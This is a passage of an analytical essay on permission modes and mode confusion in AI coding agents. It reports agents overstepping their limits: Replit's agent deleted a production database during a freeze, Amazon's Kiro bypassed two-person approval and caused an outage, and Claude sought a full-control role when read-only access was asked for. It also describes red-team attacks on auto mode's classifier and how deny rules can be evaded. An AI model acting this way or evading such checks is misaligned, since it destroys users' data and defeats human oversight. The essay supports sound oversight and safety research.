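Administrators could always turn off auto mode for new sessions, but before version 2.1.251, a session already in auto mode stayed in it until the session ended. Now the session leaves auto mode when it receives the setting, and the user sees a message with the reason. This gives administrators faster control, and it means a user's permission state can change during a task for a reason unrelated to the task.

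### Auto mode becomes the default

Claude Code sessions originally started in Manual mode. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions from 14 August. On 22 October, it said the same default would reach most of its other Claude apps on these plans the following week. Version 2.1.283 of Claude Code extended the default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Scripted runs still start in Manual mode, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law. Anthropic mainly argued that people approved 97% of permission prompts, so manual review gave less protection than it seemed to.

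Even if the classifier is the better reviewer, the change can leave people with a false belief about the mode. A developer who learned in the spring that Claude Code asks before running a command could come back in the autumn and find that it no longer does. Claude Code announces the new default once, at the top of the first terminal session it affects. Users who had chosen a different default keep it, although Claude Code asks many of them once whether they want to switch.

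One combination of settings can override even a user's choice of Manual mode. A project can have its own settings file, which normally outranks the user's personal one. If the project's file sets auto mode, Claude Code ignores that setting, but according to Anthropic's guide, it then uses the built-in default instead of the user's personal setting. This was cautious when the built-in default was Manual. Now that the default has changed, a user who chose Manual for all her sessions can open such a project in a terminal and start in auto mode. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because each rule is reasonable alone and the new default changed their combined effect.

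The display is then the user's main protection, and it has sometimes been wrong. Claude Code lets people follow a session running on their own computer from a phone or a web page. Anthropic acknowledged that before version 2.1.202, the remote screen could show a mode that the session was not in. The harness still applied the real mode, so only the label was wrong. Later versions reported every mode except bypass, so a user who switched to bypass at the computer would still see the earlier mode on the phone.

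### Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI

OpenAI's coding agent Codex and the code editor Cursor each have a permission state with human review, one with review by an AI model, and one with no review.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews | Manual | Ask for approval | Allowlist, with an empty list |
| An AI model reviews | Auto | Auto-review | Auto-review |
| No review | Bypass | Full access | Run Everything |
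| Evidence open to the reviewing model | User's messages and agent's commands, but not tool results | User's messages, agent's visible messages, commands and tool results | Can read and search files on the user's machine |
| After repeated refusals | Returns to prompts | Ends the agent's turn | The agent can try another way or ask the user |

Codex controls permissions through a sandbox and an approval policy, which a single mode label tends to merge. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox determines what a command can technically do, and the approval policy determines when the agent has to stop and ask. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that in the normal setting, a command can read files anywhere but can write only in the project and temporary folders, and has no network access. Under "Ask for approval", Codex edits project files and runs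 routine commands without asking, and prompts only when an action would go beyond the sandbox's limits. A user who moved from Claude Code's Manual mode and expected a prompt before each edit would be mistaken.

Switching to Auto-review does not change the approval boundary. A separate agent decides on requests that would otherwise have gone to the user, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". OpenAI says it uses a separate agent because the main agent's job is to finish the task, which puts it under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the reviewer sees tool outputs, which give it more evidence about the setting but also make it more exposed to hostile text.

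The two products also respond differently to repeated refusals. Codex stops the agent and warns the user after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews of a turn. This interrupts the work but doesn't change the permission state, so the user has no indirect mode change to notice. Claude Code instead changes the reviewer so that the work can continue.

On launch, Codex also suggests a starting state based on whether the project folder is under version control, meaning that software keeps a history from which a developer can restore earlier versions. It recommends letting the agent edit files if the folder is under version control, and read-only access if it isn't. The check is crude, since a folder under version control can still contain the password to a live database, but it gives the agent more freedom when its edits are easier to undo.

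Codex's newer permission profiles are named sets of limits on files and network addresses. OpenAI's *Permissions* explains that if any configuration file Codex loads contains an older sandbox setting, Codex follows that setting and ignores the profile, unless an administrator has imposed a list of permitted profiles. A user who has written a strict profile may therefore be running Codex under a forgotten setting in another file.

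Cursor's *Run Modes* describes Auto-review, the state Cursor recommends. Actions on the user's list of trusted commands run immediately, other shell commands run in a sandbox where possible, and a classifier reviews the rest. If the classifier blocks an action that the agent still judges sensible, Cursor asks the user. Cursor calls its run modes "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary".

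In June 2026 a Cursor user, Boudreaux, reported a clear case of a permission mode changing without a deliberate command in *Run mode not respected*. He had chosen Allowlist, which lets only listed commands run without his approval. When he approved a single command, the prompt included a box labelled "Enable Auto-review" that Cursor had already ticked. Clicking "Run" with the box ticked changed the mode for all his work. A reply on Cursor's behalf called the box "an intentional nudge" but accepted that the consent was not clear enough. It also noted that Auto-review still checks risky commands, so the agent could not run everything unchecked.

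This was an indirect mode change if the user did not read the box, because he approved one command and unknowingly changed the rules for every later one. If he did read it, he commanded the change. Claude Code's "Yes, and switch to auto mode" also combines approving a command with changing the mode, but the user has to select that option. OpenAI's desktop app separates the two decisions further. *权限*, a Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions guide, explains that enabling Auto-review or Full access in the settings only adds it to a menu, without selecting the mode or altering existing chats.

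In its most permissive state, Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, has its actions approved automatically. According to Docker's *YOLO Mode*, a user can enter this state by starting the agent with the option `--yolo` or by pressing Ctrl+Y during a session. In Claude Code, a user can enter bypass mode, which removes permission prompts, during a session only if she made it available at the start. This is inconvenient for someone who decides midway that she wants no prompts, but it prevents a stray key press from removing them.

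The available permission states change often. In May 2026 Cursor closed its "Ask Every Time" mode to new users, who now have to choose Allowlist and leave the list empty to get the same behaviour. Vaughan records that by the end of August OpenAI had removed the Codex option `--full-auto` and retired the approval policy `untrusted`. A developer who knew these products well in early 2026 would have had to relearn parts of them by the autumn.

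### Limits in code and limits in words

A harness enforces a limit when its code checks every tool call and refuses the forbidden ones, whatever the model produces. A stated limit is only text that the model receives. The model may follow that text reliably, but nothing stops the action if it does not.

In Claude Code's plan mode, the harness normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan. If the user started an interactive terminal session with bypass mode available, however, the harness does not block edits. The model is still told to plan without editing, but Anthropic notes that any edit it attempts will run without a permission prompt. The status bar shows "plan mode on" in both cases, so a user who chose plan mode because she believes it cannot change her files cannot tell from the label whether that is true in her session.

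In auto mode, an instruction given in conversation can block an action that would otherwise be allowed. Suppose a user writes, "Don't push until I've reviewed the changes." Pushing sends the changes to the shared server, and the default rules allow it for the project's own repository. The classifier blocks the push because it rereads the conversation, including the user's instruction, at each check. The block remains until the user lifts it in a later message, even if the agent decides that the review has taken place.

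However, the harness does not store her instruction as a rule. Anthropic warns that context compaction can remove the message that contained it, in which case the classifier can no longer enforce it. The default rules would then permit the push. Compaction would have indirectly changed what the agent may do, removing a limit the user was relying on. She would have changed nothing, and the status bar would still correctly show auto mode. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the harness keeps outside the conversation.

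Deny rules also have a weakness, because they match the text of a command and a differently written command can often have the same effect. Anthropic cautions that when Claude runs tools from inside a program it has written, it can issue shell commands in forms that the rules do not match. The check for deletions of critical folders can miss commands for a similar reason. A sandbox is stronger because the operating system restricts what a command can do, however the agent writes it. But a sandbox that lets an agent reach a database cannot distinguish reading its rows from deleting them. To prevent deletions, someone has to restrict the database account the agent uses.

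### Two incidents

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure between people and agents. All 12 occurred both when people took part in each step and when agents worked alone for longer. The paper concludes that what a person can see, stop or undo depends on how the agent is configured as well as on the model. One category, which is close to mode confusion, covers agents that went beyond what users understood they had delegated. The databases are less helpful for judging which permission states are safer, because they collect failures that became public and the reports seldom record approval settings consistently.

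In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database during a freeze on changes. Wang and colleagues quote the agent's own report: "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze." This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model can produce a fluent confession without any record of what caused its earlier output. But the deletion shows that the freeze was not enforced against that action, and that the agent's working permissions still allowed it to destroy the database. If the founder believed that the freeze would prevent changes, he was mistaken about the agent's permission state. An account with read-only access to the production data would have kept the database intact even if the agent had ignored every instruction.

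Amazon's Kiro agent had too much access from the start. According to Wang and colleagues, who cite a single source for the case, the agent was fixing a bug in 2025 with elevated access inherited from an engineer. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve production changes and took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Unlike in the Replit case, a control existed, but it did not stop an agent with that engineer's access. Organisations give engineers broad access on the assumption that they will use judgement and follow certain procedures. When an agent inherits that access, those assumptions may no longer hold.

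A classifier that reviews an agent's actions can catch some attempts to gain access. Anthropic reports that when someone there asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to grant a role with full control of the cloud account, and auto mode blocked it. The command granted more access than the request called for, which the classifier could check by comparing the two. An agent that inherits an engineer's access never has to issue such a command, so the classifier can only check how the agent uses that access.

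## Whether people notice and check what an agent may do

In Manual mode, Claude Code's permission prompts protect a user only if she reads them. In auto mode, she needs to know that the prompts have stopped and what the classifier does instead. There is far more research on whether users read prompts than on what they know about modes. None of the studies below included a mid-task question about which permission state was active, the kind of question Sarter and Woods asked pilots. The studies show how well people check an agent's actions, but give only indirect evidence of mode confusion.

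### How often people say yes

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of prompts. This rate alone is not evidence of carelessness, because most prompts concern routine commands, and if 97% of them were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97%. It is more telling that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A plan usually comes before the work starts and describes it in ordinary language, so it is easier to judge than a shell command. It also contains more to disagree with, and users may reject one just because they want a different design.

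Many users arrange to see fewer permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The share of command-line users with a standing rule that approves shell commands was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let every action run without a prompt. In 31 cases, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on files. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Reading the prompt carefully helps little unless the user also opens the script.

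### One dangerous command among many

To measure how often people stop a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor's set-up replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

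The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only the tester or only the classifier stopped, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

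The classifier stopped 937 commands, and counting the testers' refusals as well would have raised the total to 943. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they added little protection.

The testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people at different points. People may stop reading after a long run of harmless requests, or those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

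With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two points either way. The set-up raises larger doubts. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have read less carefully than a developer protecting her employer's database. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Each saw only one planted prompt, so they had no chance to learn from a mistake. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%, so a full comparison would need the share of harmless commands that each side stopped.

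Anthropic found a smaller gap in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and how explicitly the user had asked for that harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes and may have reserved manual approval for riskier work.

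### A study in which people caught more

People did much better in a simulation reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action. A second group decided only on actions a model had picked out. A third group began by writing standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money.

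The first group blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions, the second 53.9% and the third about 40%. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any amount or recipient, and nobody saw more than 18 of them. Overreach was also common, so participants regularly had reason to refuse. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad command in a long series of good ones. The number of prompts and the rarity of bad actions may explain much of the difference in results, although the two studies also differed in participants and kind of harm.

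In the second group, the model picked out all seven overreaching actions, but people approved 46% of them. Having a model find the problem and a person make the final decision therefore gave no better protection than asking people about every action. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate choices. In the first group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task did not call for but few travellers would mind.

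The third group mostly put off the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were later asked about. Yan recruited extra people for this group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison somewhat. People in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so that feeling is poor evidence that a permission system is working.

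### What developers say they check

Developers who check an agent's code carefully do not always check its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code later cannot make up for this, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than other developers. The survey cannot show why, but heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more approval prompts.

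Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time.

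About 77% of the practitioners surveyed said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. The commands planted in Anthropic's study should have prompted this kind of extra care, but most testers approved them. Either the testers were unlike the practitioners surveyed, or people overestimate how carefully they check.

People may also overestimate how well they understand the agent. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood its behaviour, while almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. One interviewee said that users cannot really perceive what subagents are doing. Subagents are helpers that the main agent starts, often several at once. Users can also misjudge what subagents are permitted to do. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes in an August revision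 that a main agent in auto mode overrides the permission mode set for a subagent. A developer who has given a subagent a stricter mode may therefore be wrong about what it can do, even though her configuration file still shows the stricter mode.

### Watching the agent work

Some agents operate a web browser while the user watches and can step in. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of supervision on websites with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others by watching a recording they could pause or skip.

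Supervision generally helped. According to the paper's table, people avoided the manipulation more often in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two, although the paper's text reports an improvement in 14. With the pre-ticked box, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. Operator may have contributed to that rise, because it had stopped to ask for confirmation on the same task in the earlier tests without a supervisor.

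The supervisors avoided more traps than when working alone but noticed slightly fewer. They reported no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. The difference is small and rests on self-reports, but the interviews suggest that supervisors noticed less because they followed the agent's path and ignored the rest of the page. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." They often stayed safe by stopping the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. This fails when the agent behaves as expected and the better option is somewhere the supervisor never looks. Thirteen people also said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices.

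In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 agent systems and warned that requiring users to watch an agent does not guarantee that they pay attention. They also found that many interfaces show that an agent is working in a sandbox, but few show whether the sandbox is still intact. A user can therefore know which mode the agent is in without knowing whether the conditions that make that mode safe still hold.

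### Incidents that people could not see or stop

Two of the 12 categories that Wang and colleagues drew from their 695 incidents concern what users could see and how soon they could act. The researchers also coded each incident as low autonomy, where the user took part in every step, or high autonomy, where the agent worked alone between contacts with the user.

"Limited visibility" means that users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next. It applied to 38 incidents, 19 at each level of autonomy. In one, a user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone.

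"No timely intervention" means the failure became visible too late for anyone to stop it. It applied to 60 incidents, 54 of them at high autonomy. For example, a Cursor agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, which was too fast for any display to have given a person time to react.

In another 42 incidents, people tried to regain control and failed. An alignment director at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent delete messages from her inbox and could not stop it from her phone. It had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the process. Yan notes that the director had told the agent to "confirm before acting", but no software enforced this instruction.

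Wang and colleagues stress that these counts do not measure how often each kind of failure occurs in use. Journalists favour severe and unusual cases, and companies seldom publish failures they catch internally. The high-autonomy incidents also come mostly from later years, when agents were more capable, so the effects of autonomy are hard to separate from those of time. The researchers also checked 280 of the 2,775 public records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed roughly 230 in all.

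### How far the cockpit comparison goes

Much of this evidence fits Bramble's explanation of Asiana 214, that people look less often at something they think a machine is controlling. It also fits the finding that pilots can look at a mode display without understanding what it means, since a developer can read a command without understanding what it does.

Another similarity is that different modes can look the same to the user. At San Francisco, HOLD looked like the ordinary speed mode until the aircraft was too slow. Auto and bypass modes also look alike most of the time, because both run commands without asking. The clearest difference appears when auto mode's classifier blocks something. Anthropic reports that this happened in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode. In the rest, a user who thought the agent was in auto mode when it was in bypass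 would probably have seen no sign of her mistake except the mode label. In Manual mode, the prompts remind the user that the agent is supposed to ask.

An aircraft keeps flying while its pilots work out what has changed, but an agent that asks for permission waits for the answer. A user in Manual mode can take as long as she likes, so her mistakes come more from habit and impatience than from lack of time. Once the agent stops asking, it no longer waits for her and may act faster than she can follow.

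Users of agents also differ from airline pilots, who train on a particular aircraft, pass tests on it and fly with a colleague who monitors them. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier research on supervising automation dealt with trained operators of machines with fixed functions, whereas agents serve ordinary users who hand over open-ended tasks in everyday language. Training could teach those users a product's few permission states but could not cover every command an agent might write.

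Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, compare their findings to automation surprise in the cockpit, but add that a general-purpose agent has a wider range of possible actions, which are harder to anticipate. They had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. The students most wanted the agent to ask first when it was about to email a professor, rating this 4.65 out of 5. They felt less strongly about being asked when the task was to check coursework before submission, which had higher stakes but a result they could verify. Some regretted letting the agent act even when they rated its work a success, because it had done something they would not have authorised.

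### Whether a classifier should replace the prompts

Supporters of automatic review argue that the realistic alternative is often no review. Writing for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) says in *Running auto mode in production* that approving each command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's staff as saying that "almost every single person" there uses auto mode, though they know its limits better than most customers do.

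The classifier makes mistakes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response. Apollo designed the attacks to defeat the classifier, so its error rate in ordinary use may be quite different. In another evaluation, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hostile web content succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode, so nearly all the protection in that test came from the model itself.

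The main argument on the other side is that people lose the ability to supervise what they no longer do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) builds on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready she is when it fails. A user who rarely sees an agent's commands may not learn what normal ones look like, and so may miss an abnormal one. The paper adds that careless approvals could make future agents worse. If developers treat approval as a sign of good work, training will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to approve without checking.

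Much of the paper's evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from developers' own accounts. It does not test whether people in auto mode know less than people in Manual mode. It also does not defend constant prompting, since it lists approval fatigue as a cause of poor oversight. Mitchell and colleagues want fewer and better-chosen decisions, regular practice without AI, and planted errors that reveal when a reviewer has stopped paying attention. Anthropic's vendor ran this kind of check once on each tester. An employer could run it routinely and give people a break or retraining after a miss, although Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance.

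The case for the classifier is strong for commands whose danger is plain from the text. Even if developers working on their own projects were four times as vigilant as Anthropic's testers, they would stop about 54% of such commands, while the classifier stops 89%. Users also lose less knowledge than it seems when the classifier replaces the prompts, because those who approve without reading learn little from them. But they do lose the regular reminder that they are responsible for checking.

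The case is weaker when the danger depends on the setting. Because the classifier does not receive tool results, the user may be the only one who knows whether a command will empty a test database or a live one. None of these studies compared people with the classifier on such commands. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but if the classifier fails to recognise such a change, the user will get no prompt to review it.

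Plans are a better place for that review, since users already reject so many of them. If a plan named every live system the agent would touch, the user could object before auto mode took over. But developers tend to treat a plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do, as Mitchell and colleagues note. An agent can depart from its plan unless the harness enforces the plan's limits.

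## Finding mode confusion in a design before it is used

Designers can look for mode confusion in a written specification before anyone has flown the aircraft or run the agent. They can check the design against a list of features that have confused people before. They can also write down a user's beliefs about the machine and have a computer search for a sequence of events that makes those beliefs false.

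### Leveson's six categories

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues published such a list in 1997, drawing on Sarter and Woods's research with pilots. *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis* (Miller and Potts, 1999) gives its six categories, all of which fit behaviour already described in AI agents.

| Category | Meaning | Example in an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
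| Interface interpretation errors | One input or display has different meanings in different modes | Claude Code shows "plan mode on" whether or not the harness blocks edits |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Similar actions have dissimilar results | Switching to Manual mode usually adds checks, but a broad allow rule can make it remove one |
| Indirect mode changes | The mode changes without a command to change it | Auto mode resumes when the user approves an action after a pause |
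| Operator authority limits | The system restricts or ignores a command | Codex ignores a permission profile if it loads an older sandbox setting |
| Unintended side effects | An action also does something the user did not expect | Approving one command in Cursor also turned on Auto-review |
| Lack of appropriate feedback | The user cannot see the current mode or a coming change | A phone following a Claude Code session did not show a switch to bypass mode |

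Leveson's group later tried the list on a flight management system loosely based on that of the MD-11 airliner. In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues describe two messages that look like opposites, "Add drag" and "Reduce drag". The pilot had to extend the speed brakes when she saw "Add drag", but she didn't have to do anything when she saw "Reduce drag", because the system would add thrust by itself if the speed kept falling. They also found an indirect mode change with poor feedback. If the aircraft went much too fast, the system stopped the descent and levelled off, but the mode display stayed the same and the pilot saw only a speed warning. Rodriguez and colleagues invented much of the design because they lacked details of the real one, so these examples demonstrate the method and don't show faults in the MD-11.

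Designers can use a checklist to find features that might mislead someone, but not to determine whether they will. Every autopilot changes mode indirectly, and removing all such changes would make it much less useful. When Leveson and Palmer examined one common pilot error in detail, they needed both the software specification and a simple model of what the pilot thought the software did.

### Running the machine beside the user's beliefs

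Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann made that comparison systematic in the early 2000s. The analyst first describes the machine as a state machine, a list of its states and the events that move it from one to another. She then writes a second state machine for the user's mental model, based on manuals, training or interviews. This second model is usually simpler, since a user doesn't need to know every internal state. Finally, she starts both models together, gives them the same events and looks for a point where they no longer match.

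In the symbols used earlier, each combined state is a pair (*M*, *B*), where *M* is the active mode and *B* is the mode the user believes is active. An event that takes the machine from *M* to *M′* and the user's model from *B* to *B′* takes the pair to (*M′*, *B′*). Because the user's model may merge several machine states into one, let *h*(*M*) be the simplified state a correctly informed user would have in mind. The design contains a trap if some sequence of events leads from the starting pair to one where *B* ≠ *h*(*M*). Degani and Heymann also look for commands that have an effect missing from the user's model, and commands that the model includes but the machine will not carry out.

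The approach also suits simpler devices. Andre and Degani (1997) used an early version to look for mode problems in a car's cruise control.

For anything larger, the analyst needs a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, demonstrated the method on an incident from a NASA simulator study of 22 airline crews. An MD-88 crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain dialled in that altitude, which armed the autopilot's capture function to level the aircraft off there. Just above 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode that flies the final curve onto the target altitude, and disarmed the capture function because it was apparently no longer needed. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel. This returned the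 autopilot to a plain climb, with nothing armed to stop the climb at 5,000 feet. The aircraft passed that altitude at about 4,000 feet per minute. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500.

Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables, which of four vertical modes was active and whether a capture was armed. The pilot in his model had one belief, that an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms it. The pilot and autopilot agree as long as the pilot expects a capture exactly when the autopilot has one armed or is already levelling off. The model checker took 0.24 seconds to find a sequence of three events that breaks this agreement: the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft comes near the altitude, and the pilot selects vertical speed.

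Leveson and Palmer had proposed a repair that keeps the capture armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude. Rushby applied it and ran the search again. Now selecting altitude hold during the climb disarmed the capture, although in the pilot's model it stayed armed. He changed that and ran a third search, which found that if the pilot pressed the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off, she would believe she had cancelled the capture, but the aircraft would keep levelling off. He made the autopilot ignore the button at that stage, and the search then covered all seven remaining states without finding a disagreement.

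Rediscovering a known incident is a weak test of the search, because Rushby knew what he was looking for. The altitude hold problem is better evidence, because Leveson and Palmer had examined their repair by hand and had not reported that problem, though they did warn that the repair might have unwanted effects elsewhere. Rushby did not know whether his description matched the real autopilot, so his results are stronger evidence about the search than about the MD-88.

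### Searching without a user model

Some useful searches examine only the machine. Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003) looked for every way a realistic specification could enter its default roll mode, which takes over when another mode drops out, in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*. They started with 19 known ways and used a theorem prover to try to prove there were no others. The proof failed and exposed two more. Neither was surprising in hindsight, but people who knew the specification well had missed both.

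The developers of a coding agent could ask the same question about the agent's most permissive states. There are at least five ways to enter Claude Code's auto mode, and anyone compiling such a list from documentation is in the same position as the engineers who listed 19.

Joshi and colleagues also tested whether any two states with different modes could look identical on the pilot's display, and found no such pair in their model. Claude Code's plan mode would fail this test because its label is the same whether or not the harness blocks edits.

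Joshi and colleagues also searched for information that the pilot needs but cannot see. They found that pressing the flight director switch only sometimes turned off the mode labels, depending partly on whether the copilot's flight director was on. The pilot could check that only by looking across at the copilot's display. They thought this case was probably harmless, but the same search would find a permission setting that changes what a key does and appears only in a configuration file.

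### A worked example: Shift+Tab in plan mode

In late November 2026, Anthropic's guide to Claude Code still gave Shift+Tab two meanings in plan mode. Pressing it exited plan mode if no approval prompt was open, but approved the plan if Claude had presented one and was waiting for an answer. The guide advised users who wanted to leave plan mode at that point to press Esc first.

The example assumes that auto mode is available and bypass mode is not. Four machine states are enough:

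- **Planning:** plan mode is on and no approval prompt is open.
- **Prompt open:** plan mode is on and Claude is waiting for an answer about the plan.
- **Left:** the session is in another mode and nobody has approved the plan.
- **Approved:** the session is in another mode and Claude has started to carry out the plan.

| Machine state | Claude presents a plan | Shift+Tab | Esc, or "No, keep planning" | A "Yes" option |
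|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Prompt open | Left | – | – |
| Prompt open | – | **Approved** | Planning | Approved |
| Left | – | Left | – | – |
| Approved | – | Approved | – | – |

Pressing Shift+Tab again changes the permission mode but not whether the plan is approved. The example stops before the cycle returns to plan mode.

The user in this example ignores the prompt when she presses Shift+Tab. She has three states in mind (planning, left and approved) and two rules: Shift+Tab always leaves plan mode, and only choosing a "Yes" option approves a plan. Her "planning" state covers the machine's first two states, so the appearance of a prompt does not by itself make her wrong. This user model is an assumption, and nobody has measured how many people think this way, but it is a natural generalisation from what the key does in the rest of the product.

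Four machine states and three beliefs make 12 possible pairs, but only five are reachable from the start:

| Pair | Machine | User's belief | Next pair | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | Planning | Plan appears: 2. Shift+Tab: 3 | Yes |
| 2 | Prompt open | Planning | Shift+Tab: 5. "Yes": 4. Esc or "No": 1 | Yes |
| 3 | Left | Left | Shift+Tab: 3 | Yes |
| 4 | Approved | Approved | Shift+Tab: 4 | Yes |
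| 5 | Approved | Left | Shift+Tab: 5 | **No** |

The shortest path to disagreement has two events: Claude presents the plan, and the user presses Shift+Tab. A single event leads only to pair 2 or pair 3, and her belief is correct in both. At pair 5, Claude is working on a plan she believes she has abandoned. If approval has put the session in Manual mode, the first edit will bring up a prompt and she may catch the mistake. In auto mode, edits inside the project folder go ahead without a prompt.

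A user who knows both meanings of the key can still make the same mistake. Suppose she decides to leave plan mode while Claude is still working, and the prompt opens just before she presses the key. Like the MD-88 captain, she knows the rules but her information about the system's state is a fraction of a second out of date, so better documentation would not help her.

### Testing two repairs

One repair is to give approval its own key. If Shift+Tab then does nothing at the prompt, the user cannot approve a plan by accident, but she will think she has left plan mode when she has not. This is an ignored command, and the main harm is likely to be confusion about why Claude is not making edits. If Shift+Tab instead leaves plan mode at the prompt, as it does elsewhere, the disagreement disappears.

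The other repair is to keep the key and ask for confirmation, which adds a fifth machine state. Suppose a second press of Shift+Tab confirms. A user in plan mode who wants Manual mode has to press the key twice, first to reach auto and then Manual, so she will press it twice without reading anything and approve the plan. The confirmation lengthens the path to an unintended approval from two events to three without removing it. If she instead has to choose an option worded "Yes, approve this plan", she knows from her own rules what it does, and the search finds no unintended approval.

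| Design | User's belief after Shift+Tab at the prompt | Shortest path to an unintended approval |
|---|---|---|
| Present behaviour | Wrong: the plan has approval | Plan appears, Shift+Tab |
| Separate approval key; Shift+Tab does nothing | Wrong: plan mode is still on | None |
| Separate approval key; Shift+Tab leaves plan mode | Right | None |
| Confirmation by a second Shift+Tab | Wrong: the harness is waiting for confirmation | Plan appears, Shift+Tab, Shift+Tab |
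| Confirmation by a worded option | Wrong until she reads the question | None |

The separate key with a consistent Shift+Tab is the best of these, because it does not depend on the user reading anything. The "None" entries are correct only under the model's assumption that the user chooses "Yes" deliberately. If Enter accepts a highlighted "Yes", a user who thinks she is sending a message could still approve a plan, and the analyst would have to add Enter to the table.

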